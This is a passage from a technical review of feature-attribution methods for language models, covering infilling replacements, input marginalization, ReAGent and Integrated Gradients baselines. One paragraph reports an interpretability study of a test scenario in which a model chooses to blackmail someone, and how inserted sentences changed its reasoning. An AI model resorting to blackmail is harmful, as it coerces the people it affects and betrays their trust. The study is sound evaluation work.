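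The agreement among the three editors is weaker evidence, because they had the same kind of training on the same data and would probably agree even if they shared a bias. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh themselves warn that an editor may exploit the same shortcuts as the model under test.

Ties may also affect the correlations. On AG-News, the editors changed the fine-tuned model's answer for only 14% to 25% of texts, so for most texts every attribution method reached the 50% limit and tied. If the code breaks ties in a fixed order, those texts count as perfect agreement. This could partly explain why AG-News, the dataset with the fewest changed answers, has the highest correlations in the fine-tuned model, at 0.81 to 0.99.

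The attribution methods also differed less in the instruction-tuned model. On SST-2 with the smallest editor, the fine-tuned model changed its answer after losing an average of 33.5% of tokens when gradient norm ranked them, and 44.6% when the ranking was random. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.4% and 44.8%. When methods are almost equally good, small disturbances can reorder them, so some of the disagreement would probably remain even with perfectly familiar inputs.

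### Does fine-tuning make removal safe?

The likelihood results don't show that fine-tuning a decoder on the task makes every removal method acceptable. On SST-2, texts with 10% to 50% of their tokens replaced by the mask token exceeded the threshold at most 0.5% of the time for the fine-tuned model, compared with about 1% for ordinary texts. The measure rates these texts as no stranger than ordinary ones, so it has stopped detecting the problem.

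Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the low shares in a similar way. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning erases general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect changes of style. Their fine-tuned Gemma learned to predict labels, and that training did not reward it for keeping good estimates of how likely a text is.

The rank correlations are better evidence that fine-tuning helps, because they depend on the labels and not on the likelihood. A fine-tuned classifier gives similar rankings however the words are removed, so comparisons of attribution methods on it depend less on the removal method. But this could be because the classifier relies on a few strong words, and removing them by any method changes its answer. Similar rankings don't show that the classifier has learned what a gap means, which is what counterfactual training is meant to teach.

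Fine-tuning, like counterfactual training, produces a different model, so explaining that model doesn't explain an instruction-tuned assistant already in use. Lv and colleagues' gap-filling method has the same limitation, although it is the closest thing to mask-token training for an existing decoder. During fine-tuning, it replaces 15% of the tokens with padding that no other token can attend to, and the model predicts the missing words. Lv and colleagues used it to teach Llama models to recall facts in reverse order and didn't test attributions, but the training at least includes texts with hidden tokens.

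An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret in an assistant. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a large language model may go on predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. If an explanation named those words as the reason for the prediction, the unchanged answer could mean that the explanation was wrong, or that the model used the words when they were present and relied on its training when they were missing. Unnatural text may even make an assistant refuse to answer, and a test would then record a large effect unrelated to the removed evidence.

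### Larger and newer models

Gemma-2b is a small model from 2024. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that measure how unfamiliar altered inputs are to larger decoder models. Liu and colleagues scored attribution methods on newer models no larger than 4 billion parameters, but did not measure unfamiliarity.

The Gemma percentages may not hold for larger models. Barbero and colleagues found stronger sinks in larger Llama models, which should reduce the effect of changing a single word but might also make disturbing the sink more harmful. Some newer models alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a recent window. Peng and colleagues report that, in these models, only the whole-text layers have a sink at the first position.

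Anyone with a model's weights can remove tokens at random from labelled texts and compare how much accuracy the model loses with each removal method, as Hase and colleagues did for BERT. This check is more informative than the likelihood test. For an instruction-tuned model, it should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

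## Is a real word a better stand-in than a blank?

The editors that kept Gemma's inputs familiar did so by filling the gaps with real words, but this also changes what the score measures. A blank, such as a mask token or a deleted position, gives a comparison of the text with and without the word, while a replacement gives a comparison between the word and others that could take its place.

In a review that calls a film "a bit disappointing", replacing "bit" with a blank leaves "disappointing" in place, so "bit" seems to have little effect. Some likely replacement words, such as "very", are harsher, and compared with those, "bit" softens the verdict. Kim and colleagues found this softening effect with replacement words but not with padding. The two methods measure different things, so their scores can differ without either being wrong.

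### Where the replacement words come from

Most replacement methods compute some version of this formula:

score = f(x) − Σ_v q(v) · f(x with v in place of the word)

Here f is the model's probability for its original answer, and q(v) is the probability of drawing the word v as a replacement. The methods differ mainly in q.

| Source of the replacement | What the score compares the word with | What the replacement can bring in |
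|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from the vocabulary | Any entry at all, including word fragments | Mostly nonsense, and now and then a strong word that has nothing to do with the text |
| Draw by frequency in a corpus | The corpus's common words and punctuation, wherever the gap is | Little meaning of its own, but often broken grammar |
| Infilling | Words that fit the gap | A fluent text that may make a different claim |

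Kim and colleagues tried three ways of choosing replacement words on a BERT sentiment classifier. When they drew words uniformly at random, the heatmaps failed to highlight sensible words. Drawing words in proportion to their frequency in the training data made the heatmaps slightly clearer, but still misleading. Infilling with an ordinary pretrained BERT highlighted the important words, but also gave "film" a score of 0.256 and "movie" 0.631, which seems odd for words that appear in good and bad reviews alike. After they fine-tuned the infilling BERT on the review dataset, the two scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

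These heatmaps were judged by eye on a few sentences, so the comparison shows which scores look reasonable but not whether they are faithful. It does show that the infiller matters, because changing it halved the score of "movie" even though the classifier stayed the same.

### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues call their method input marginalization. It hides one token, asks BERT how likely each vocabulary entry is in that position, runs the classifier with each candidate and averages the results with BERT's probabilities as weights. The score is then a difference of log-odds instead of a difference of probabilities:

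score = log₂ odds(f(x)) − log₂ odds(average), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

In the earlier example, "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing the second comma with padding lowers the probability of positive from 0.979 to 0.890, which gives the comma a log-odds score of about 2.5. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so "not" lowers the average over BERT's candidates by about 0.001. The word "a", with a probability of 0.009, lowers the average by even less. If no other candidate changed the classifier's output, the comma would score about 0.07.

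The full average requires running the classifier once for each of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary entries, for every token in the text. Kim and colleagues therefore skip candidates to which BERT gives a probability below 0.00001. This leaves an average of 791 runs per token, and the scores have a 0.9999 correlation with those from the full average. A cutoff of 0.001 needs only 33 runs per token and still gives a correlation of 0.993. Even at that cutoff, a 20-word sentence would take several hundred runs, compared with 20 for deletion.

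To test the scores, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens of 700 film-review sentences with infilled words, one by one, until 20% of the tokens had been replaced. They measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, where a smaller area means the top-ranked tokens mattered more. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for padding. The differences are small, and the test replaces tokens the same way input marginalization does, which favours its scores.

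They also used the dataset's word-level labels, in which people marked words as positive, negative or neutral. Over 500 explanations, neutral words scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. Neutral words should not sway a sentiment classifier much, but the lower score does not by itself show that input marginalization is more accurate. Neutral words include "the", "of" and most punctuation, which are the easiest words to guess from context. As shown below, infilling gives such words low scores whether or not the classifier uses them.

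### OLM, and new meaning in the gap

In the same year, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposed nearly the same method, called OLM. OLM draws 100 replacement words per position from BERT and takes a plain difference of probabilities.

One argument for using a real word starts from an imagined sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." breaks the sentence, so the prediction flips to negative. But deleting "It's" or "a" may do the same. Whatever the words mean, every word in a positive review could then get a high score, and no word in a negative review would. Fluent replacements avoid this because they keep the text grammatical.

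Fluent replacements cause a different problem, because they can add sentiment of their own. The OLM paper's example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Of the seven methods compared, only OLM and a variant of it gave "forced" a high score. The paper lists the most common replacements for "forced", which make up 43 of the 100 draws. In 24 of these draws, with words including "familiar", "cold" and "old", the classifier still called the review negative. In the other 19, with words including "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", it switched to positive with near certainty in almost every case.

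The classifier labels "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as positive, but "forced" gets its high score because BERT filled the gap with praise. Deletion gives "forced" little credit because the other words seem to be enough for a negative verdict without it. OLM is therefore useful for finding out whether a different opening adjective could have changed the verdict, but misleading about whether the classifier needed "forced".

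The variant OLM-S measures only the second of these. It is the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the replacement words, so it doesn't depend on the original word.

Harbecke and Alt also correlated OLM's scores with those from deletion, using RoBERTa classifiers on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is unsurprising, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while a good infiller tends to produce a grammatical one. The two methods therefore score words differently, but Harbecke and Alt didn't test which is more faithful. They acknowledge that a language model can produce text that is grammatical but makes no sense for the task.

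### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues raised the most serious objection to infilling. The infiller often guesses the very word it is supposed to replace. Write w for the original word. Since the probabilities q(v) add up to one, the formula above can be rewritten as

score = Σ_v q(v) · [f(x) − f(x with v)]

When v is the original word, the text is unchanged and the bracket is zero. The weights of all the other words add up to 1 − q(w), and no bracket can be larger than 1 in size. Therefore

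|score| ≤ 1 − q(w)

If the infiller gives the original word a probability of 0.98, the score can't exceed 0.02, whatever the classifier does.

Pham and colleagues illustrate this with a positive review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". With the other word visible, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793 and "stone" 0.9760, so infilling can give them scores of at most 0.021 and 0.024. If a classifier called a review positive exactly when it contained "stepping", deletion would give the word a score of 1. Infilling would give it 0.021, close to the 0 it would give if the classifier ignored the word.

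The bound applies to differences in probability. On the log-odds scale that Kim and colleagues use, it is much looser for confident classifiers. If f(x) is 0.9, a 2% drop in the average moves the log-odds by about 0.27, but if f(x) is 0.999, the same drop moves them by about 4.4. A predictable word can therefore get a high log-odds score, but only if the few unlikely alternatives change the prediction drastically. In the "stepping stone" example, the next candidates are "rolling" and "casting", which probably don't change it that much. Pham and colleagues found scores near zero there even after randomising the classifier's final layer three times.

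Predictable words are common. Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time in three datasets, and BERT's top guess was the original word in 49% of cases for film reviews, 59% for sentence pairs and 65% for reading comprehension, where the texts are much longer and give more clues. When BERT guessed right, it gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, so the score for a typical word of this kind can't be much above 0.19. Among the words that human annotators had marked as important, BERT's top guess was right in 41%, 43% and 69% of cases, respectively.

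As with the mask token in "a moving and MASK film", a score near zero can correctly measure what the word adds to its context and still badly understate how much the classifier relied on it. Most heatmap readers probably want to know what the classifier relied on.

One could leave the original word out of the average and rescale the other weights to add up to one. With "stepping" left out, "rolling" would get about 24% of the weight and "casting" about 10%. This arguably fits the question "this word or another word?". Pham and colleagues object that the remaining words are implausible in that position, so the altered text would again be unfamiliar to the classifier, which is the problem infilling was meant to solve.

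Uniform random draws avoid the bound because they almost never restore the original word, but they have the same problem with unfamiliar texts. Replacing a whole phrase at once is more promising. BERT can guess each word of "hot air balloons" from the other two, but guessing all three would be much harder. Pham and colleagues also suggest that infilling may work better for phrases than for single words.

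### Infilling against deletion

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with plain deletion on BERT classifiers for the same three tasks. They first checked how well the words each method highlighted matched the words human annotators had marked. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a method highlights most of the annotators' words and few others.

| Dataset | Deletion | Input marginalization |
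|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| Sentence pairs, words marked by at least two annotators | 0.544 | 0.524 |
| Sentence pairs, words marked by all three | 0.521 | 0.457 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.232 | 0.093 |

Deletion did better everywhere, and the gap was widest on MultiRC, where input marginalization found only 6% of the marked words and deletion found 29%. The bound predicts this, since MultiRC has the longest texts and the most predictable words. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and the MultiRC classifier was right only 69% of the time, so it may not have been relying on the sentences that people marked.

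They also ran the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues on the film reviews, removing the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the words and training five new classifiers each time. A bigger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking of the words. With 10% deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when the words were ranked by deletion, to 76.2% when they were ranked by input marginalization, and to 89.2% when they were chosen at random. The 1.6-point difference between the two methods was the only significant one in six comparisons, three of which replaced the words with BERT's instead of deleting them.

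In the retraining results, infilling a single word brings no visible gain over deleting it, despite much more computation. This is likely because deleting one word does little harm. Deletion lowered the classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 3.5 points, against 2.2 points for infilling, so there was little unfamiliarity for infilling to reduce. The results don't show that deletion is better.

### When many words go at once

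LIME's altered texts lose about half their words on average, and deleting that many does much more damage. Pham and colleagues found that accuracy on such texts fell by 16 points for film reviews and 26 points for sentence pairs. They therefore built a version of LIME that fills every gap with BERT's most likely word, and compared it with ordinary LIME using 1,000 altered texts per review.

Infilling helped LIME under retraining, where lower accuracy after deletion means a better ranking of the words. With 10% of the words deleted, new classifiers reached 75.5% accuracy with ordinary LIME's ranking and 74.0% with the infilling version's. With 30% deleted, the figures were 77.5% and 70.8%. The gap also appeared when BERT's words filled the deleted positions before retraining, though it almost vanished at 30%.

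Ordinary LIME's accuracy figure rose as more words were deleted, which loss of evidence alone can't explain. The new classifiers may have learned from the pattern of missing words. That makes the 30% figure unreliable for comparison, but infilling was also ahead at 10% and 20%.

Infilling brought no benefit when explanations were compared with human annotations. LIME's F1 score was 0.568 with deletion and 0.557 with infilling, and fine-tuning the infiller on film reviews didn't change this. Infilling also didn't help in the tests of MExGen, which removes only a few units at a time.

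Removing many words at once also makes predictable words less of a problem. If LIME removes "stepping" but keeps "stone", BERT will probably put "stepping" back, and LIME will wrongly record it as absent. But in about a quarter of the altered texts, LIME removes both words, and BERT must fill them in from the rest of the sentence. Those texts can show that a classifier relies on the phrase, and infilling one word at a time never produces them.

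### Infilling for decoder models

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, applied the idea to models that generate text. Their method, available in Inseq as ReAgent, explains why a decoder predicted a particular next token. It starts with random scores for the tokens of the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts.
2. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
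3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others in proportion to the fall.

The method stops when the decoder still ranks the target among its top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. The final scores are the average of three such runs. The method doesn't use the decoder's weights, so it also works through an interface that returns probabilities.

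Zhao and Shan tested ReAgent on six decoders from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In one prompt, a narrator arrives in Tennessee, tells an irrelevant story and then mentions staying in "my favorite city". The model continues with "Nashville". ReAgent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while Integrated Gradients also gave credit to the irrelevant story. Zhao and Shan also compared ReAgent with seven other methods, using versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that, like Huang and Chan's, zero out embeddings at random. ReAgent came first in 17 of 18 averages. This result can't be explained by ReAgent being tested with the same kind of replacement it uses for scoring, because the test uses zero vectors and ReAgent uses words.

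The plausibility of the replacement words may not be the reason either. In an appendix, Zhao and Shan replaced RoBERTa's predictions with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The table gives the average number of steps before the method stopped and the comprehensiveness score, as a logarithm relative to random attributions. A higher comprehensiveness score is better.

| Model | Steps, RoBERTa's words | Steps, random tokens | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa's words | Comprehensiveness, random tokens |
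|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M | 244 | 4,041 | 2.27 | 5.58 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 239 | 4,379 | 5.11 | 8.17 |
| GPT-J 6B | 364 | 3,126 | 2.74 | 6.91 |
| OPT 350M | 108 | 3,776 | 3.14 | 3.95 |
| OPT 1.3B | 265 | 4,291 | 4.66 | 7.51 |
| OPT 6.7B | 259 | 4,878 | 7.49 | 9.43 |

Zhao and Shan conclude that random tokens bring no consistent gain in faithfulness, but random tokens scored better than RoBERTa's words on comprehensiveness in all six models. They also scored better on sufficiency in four of the six, mostly by small margins. The clear advantage of RoBERTa's words is speed, since the method needed about 9 to 35 times fewer steps with them.

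This comparison doesn't show which replacement is better, because the two versions also ran for very different numbers of steps. More steps mean more altered texts and less noisy scores, so random tokens might have done worse if both versions had run for the same number. Random tokens may also suit a test that zeroes embeddings, because both give the decoder inputs unlike ordinary text. A third version used random words of the same part of speech, which keeps most of the grammar but not the meaning. It scored lower on comprehensiveness than the version using RoBERTa's words in five of the six models.

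*Noiser* (2025) avoids having to choose a replacement by adding a limited amount of noise to the input. On prompts from Wikipedia biographies, it scored higher on both measures than SHAP, Integrated Gradients and four other methods in six newer decoders, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These measures don't show whether noise would also work better than replacement words.

### Letting the decoder fill its own gaps

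RoBERTa's idea of a likely word may differ from that of the decoder being explained. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* therefore takes the probabilities from the decoder itself. A decoder only gives the probability of a token from the text before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to take the text after the gap into account:

q(v) ∝ P(v | text before) × P(text after | text before, v)

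A candidate gets a high weight if the decoder assigns a high probability both to the candidate at that position and to the rest of the prompt following it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its weighted average probability over all candidates. Computing this exactly requires a run for every vocabulary entry at every position, which is a lot of computation even for the models tested, which had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

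The bound for predictable words also applies to this score. The average includes the original word with weight q(w), so it is at least q(w) times the original probability, and the score is at most log(1 / q(w)). At q(w) = 0.98, this maximum is again about 0.02. Negative scores have no such limit, because an alternative can make the response far more probable than the original word did.

Across eight models and seven prompts, scores near zero mostly went to tokens that the model could easily guess from the rest of the prompt. The paper treats this as desirable, and even as a sign that a model has learned its training data well. But in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many tokens scored near zero even though the model could not guess them.

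A near-zero score can mean two things. If the infiller had many plausible words for the gap and the response hardly changed, the word had little effect on the model. If the infiller gave the original word a probability q(w) near 1, the score would be near zero however much the model relied on the word. Printing q(w) next to each score would let a reader tell these cases apart without extra computation.

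Infilling single tokens can also create words that don't exist. In one prompt, Llama 3.2 1B split "Passage" into two tokens and ranked "entence" above "age" as the second, which gives "Passentence". The model answered the question properly with this non-word in the prompt, but its response to the original prompt was confused.

### Replacing whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. They replace a sentence by having the model continue from that point 100 times, then compare the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence is kept. As with predictable words, the model often writes nearly the same thing again. To avoid this, they keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings. If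 the model almost always writes the same thing, few continuations remain, and they warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that a replacement needs to be more than fluent. In a test scenario where a model can blackmail someone, they inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in another context, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. The other sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or quickly overrode them.

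These experiments add sentences instead of removing them, but the same thing could happen with a removed sentence if its replacement doesn't fit. The model may also bring a removed idea back a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until it doesn't come back. Before this correction, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important to the blackmail decision, but afterwards the sentences in which the model made its plan seemed more important than the rest.

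## Which baseline should Integrated Gradients use for text?

Integrated Gradients compares the text with a baseline, an input that represents absence. Between the two, it gives the model vectors that don't correspond to any word, whereas infilling replaces the missing word with a real one. Choosing a baseline is like choosing a removal method, and it can change the scores just as much. For BERT-style classifiers, most of the evidence favours a baseline made of mask tokens, although one study found it the worst of four. No baseline has comparable support for decoder models.

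### How the method works

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a simple function to show why the gradient at the input isn't enough. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from the baseline, here x = 0, to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. This includes the rise between 0 and 1, so x gets a score of 1.

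For text, the score of token i is

score_i = Σ_j (x_ij − b_ij) · G_ij

Here x_ij is the j-th number in token i's embedding and b_ij is the corresponding number in the baseline. G_ij is the average gradient of the output f with respect to the embedding's j-th number, taken over the inputs b + α(x − b) as α goes from 0 to 1. All the tokens move together, so at α = 0.5 every token is halfway between its baseline and its real embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the average within 5% of its exact value. For a translation model they needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

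The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ_i score_i = f(x) − f(b)

The tokens' attributions add up to the model's output for the text minus its output at the baseline, so the baseline affects their total. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives one review log-odds of +3 for positive and another −3. If its log-odds at the baseline are 0, the attributions total +3 and −3. If the baseline log-odds are 1.5, the totals are +1.5 and −4.5, and the words in the negative review together look three times as influential as those in the positive one, although the classifier is equally sure of both.

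### A different baseline can flip the sign

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model. Take a text with a single token whose embedding is (3, 1), and a model that multiplies the two numbers by the weights 1 and 2 and adds the results. The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the gradient is (1, 2) everywhere. With a baseline of zeros, the token's score is

(3 − 0) × 1 + (1 − 0) × 2 = 5

With the baseline (2, 2), it is

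(3 − 2) × 1 + (1 − 2) × 2 = −1

Both scores satisfy completeness, because the model's output is 0 for the zero baseline and 6 for (2, 2). The token raises the output relative to the zero baseline and lowers it relative to (2, 2). Someone who sees only the heatmap would read the positive score as evidence for the label and the negative score as evidence against it.

### The path between two embeddings

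The point halfway between the embeddings (2, 2) and (3, 1) is (2.5, 1.5), which is probably not the embedding of any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that the gradients at such points are unreliable because the model has only learned to handle real embeddings. They measure the problem as the average distance from each point on the path to its nearest embedding in the vocabulary. On SST-2 film reviews, with padding as the baseline, this distance was 0.302 for BERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa.

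Their alternative keeps the path closer to real words. Starting from the original word, it picks a nearby word from the vocabulary, adjusts that word's embedding so that every number in it lies between the current point and the baseline, and repeats until it reaches the baseline. One version of this method cut the distances to 0.249 and 0.460. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292 for BERT but fell from 0.222 to 0.218 for RoBERTa.

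Keeping each token near a real word doesn't make the whole input a sensible text, because all the tokens still move at once. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the other words as they are. By completeness, a word's score before normalisation is then

f(x) − f(x with the mask token in place of the word)

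Enguehard's score for a word is the leave-one-out score with the mask token as filler. The normalisation divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. One extra run of the model per word would give the same result, apart from rounding, as the 50 gradient steps per word that Enguehard used.

Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients can give different scores. Suppose a model's output is u × v, where u is 1 if "not" is present, v is 1 if "good" is present, and both are 0 at the baseline. Removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word 1. Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.5, because its scores add up to the total change in output from the baseline, which is 1.

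### Arguments for each baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding vector as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that, unlike a black image, it is not a valid input. Their text models were a convolutional question classifier and a recurrent translation system. The argument may not carry over to BERT, which learned its embeddings by predicting words rather than by solving the task at hand.

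With a zero baseline, a token's score is its average gradient multiplied by its own embedding, so tokens with embeddings close to zero tend to get low scores. This is fine if those tokens are unimportant, but otherwise it hides words that matter. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that multiplying by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information. Instead, they learn a replacement vector and a small network that replaces as many tokens as it can without changing the model's output.

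**Padding.** Enguehard objects that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning. He writes this embedding as a row of zeros, in which case the objection applies equally to the zero baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training has changed the padding embedding. This is closer to the truth for BERT, because pretraining does change its padding embedding. In either case, training does not make padding represent a missing word.

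Enguehard argues that the mask token's embedding should ideally be equally close to every word, because models learn it by restoring hidden words. But in BERT's training the mask token almost always appeared among real words, and a baseline made only of mask tokens has none. In tests by Madsen and colleagues, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning handled such inputs badly. The mask token may therefore be the best available baseline and still not be neutral.

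### What should the model output at the baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. This suits an image classifier with hundreds of classes, where a near-zero probability for every class that matters means that the model detects nothing in particular. In a classifier with two classes, a near-zero probability for "positive" means that the model predicts "negative" with high confidence, so the neutral value is a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of zero.

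Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to convey no signal as well as produce a neutral output. They point out that tiny changes to a picture of something else could make it score zero for "elephant". Attributions computed against that picture would partly reflect the picture itself.

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output at baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
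|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Mask token | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Some of these outputs exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. If they are log-odds, the model assigns a probability of about 0.75 to a baseline of 100 padding tokens and about 0.52 to one of 100 mask tokens. If they are the raw score of one class, a value near zero doesn't show that the model is undecided, because the probability depends on the gap between the two classes' scores. For a very short text, neither token gives an output near zero.

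### Mask against padding on sentiment classifiers

Enguehard tested ordinary Integrated Gradients with both baselines on three models and three sets of film reviews. The table gives comprehensiveness after removing the top 20% of tokens (higher is better), with padding first and mask second.

| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.235 → 0.345 |
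| IMDB | 0.186 → 0.534 | 0.169 → 0.441 | 0.117 → 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 → 0.341 | 0.151 → 0.354 | 0.201 → 0.307 |

The mask token did better than the padding token on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all nine cases. Enguehard also reports a log-odds measure, but it isn't a fair comparison of the baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so it should get the same results in the mask and padding tests. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were nearly the same in both, but its log-odds result for BERT on SST-2 was −0.263 in the mask tests and −0.454 in the padding tests. The log-odds test itself must have changed, probably because it replaced words with whichever token served as the baseline.

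Using the mask token as the baseline also reversed the advantage of the bent paths. Sanyal and Ren's method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness in all nine of Enguehard's cases with padding, but did worse in all nine with the mask token. Where the path starts therefore seems to matter more than whether it stays close to real words.

The choice of baseline could also account for the whole improvement reported by Sinha Roy and Kundu, who changed the path and the baseline together. Their method, with the mask token, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.293 for BERT on SST-2, compared with 0.237 for the ordinary method. But Enguehard got 0.345 in the same setting with a straight path and the mask token. The straight path from the mask token scored higher than Sinha Roy and Kundu's method in all six combinations of model and review dataset that both papers cover, though the margins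 are rough because the papers drew different samples of reviews.

### A study that prefers zero

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, came to a different conclusion. They explained BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on setting and reaching goals. The score can be positive or negative, so zero is a natural neutral point.

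They compared baselines of zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average of all RoBERTa's embeddings, leaving the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged. Their texts were 1,600 tweets about Covid-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from accounts of verbal abuse and 300 very short tweets. They used 300 steps and three kinds of check:

- On comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the four baselines did almost equally well, but the mask token was consistently the worst, by a small and statistically significant margin.
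- The output at the baseline was closest to zero for the zero vectors, except for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens. The mask token's output was nearly constant but further from zero. Padding and the average embedding gave the highest outputs on long texts.
- The approximation error measures how far the sum of the scores is from f(x) − f(b), as a share of that difference. The mask token had the lowest error, zeros were slightly behind, and padding and the average did worst.

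They chose zeros because this baseline was among the best on every check.

The approximation error shouldn't weigh much in this choice. It measures whether enough steps were used, and more steps reduce it whatever the baseline represents. In Enguehard's tests on BERT, going from 50 to 250 steps cut the gap between the sum of the attributions and its target from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.352. The error is also divided by f(x) − f(b), so it becomes large when the output at the baseline is close to the output for the text. This may partly explain why padding and the average embedding, which have high outputs, looked bad.

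### Planted shortcuts

Comprehensiveness itself requires a method for removing tokens, so it is awkward to use for comparing baselines. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by building classifiers for which they knew which tokens should matter. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, with labels that depended only on those tokens. In the simplest case, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the two harder cases, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together or on the order of two tokens.

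The classifiers correctly labeled at least 99.7% of the test texts with planted tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original data correctly labeled 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predicted label, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top. The table gives the share of planted tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked there, averaged here over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

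| Baseline | BERT, scores from logits | BERT, scores from probabilities | Recurrent network, scores from logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Mask token (BERT) or unknown token (recurrent network) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Padding token | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The mask token was clearly the best baseline for BERT, but only with logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. In the recurrent network, all three baselines did well and zeros were slightly ahead, which suits the kind of model Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind.

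Results vary a lot around these averages. For one-token shortcuts with logits, the mask token baseline found 99% of the planted tokens in IMDB reviews but 71% in SST-2, where padding found 79%. Each result comes from one trained model, so small differences mean little. With a zero baseline, the BERT results match those for gradient times input to two decimals in all nine settings, for both logits and probabilities. Bastings and colleagues conclude that the number of steps makes no difference with this baseline. But such close agreement is surprising in a model as non-linear as BERT, so the code would be worth checking.

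The planted tokens might also have put the zero baseline at a disadvantage. They were new to the vocabulary, and if their embeddings stayed short during fine-tuning, a zero baseline would have given them low scores even if the classifier relied on them heavily.

The length of the gradient at each token's embedding, which needs no baseline, beat all of these on BERT. It found 98% of the planted tokens on average, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. It found only 61% on the recurrent network. Its scores are all positive, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the label from one that opposes it.

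### Why the results differ

Enguehard and Aghababaei et al. reach opposite conclusions about the mask token, even though both tested RoBERTa models using the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

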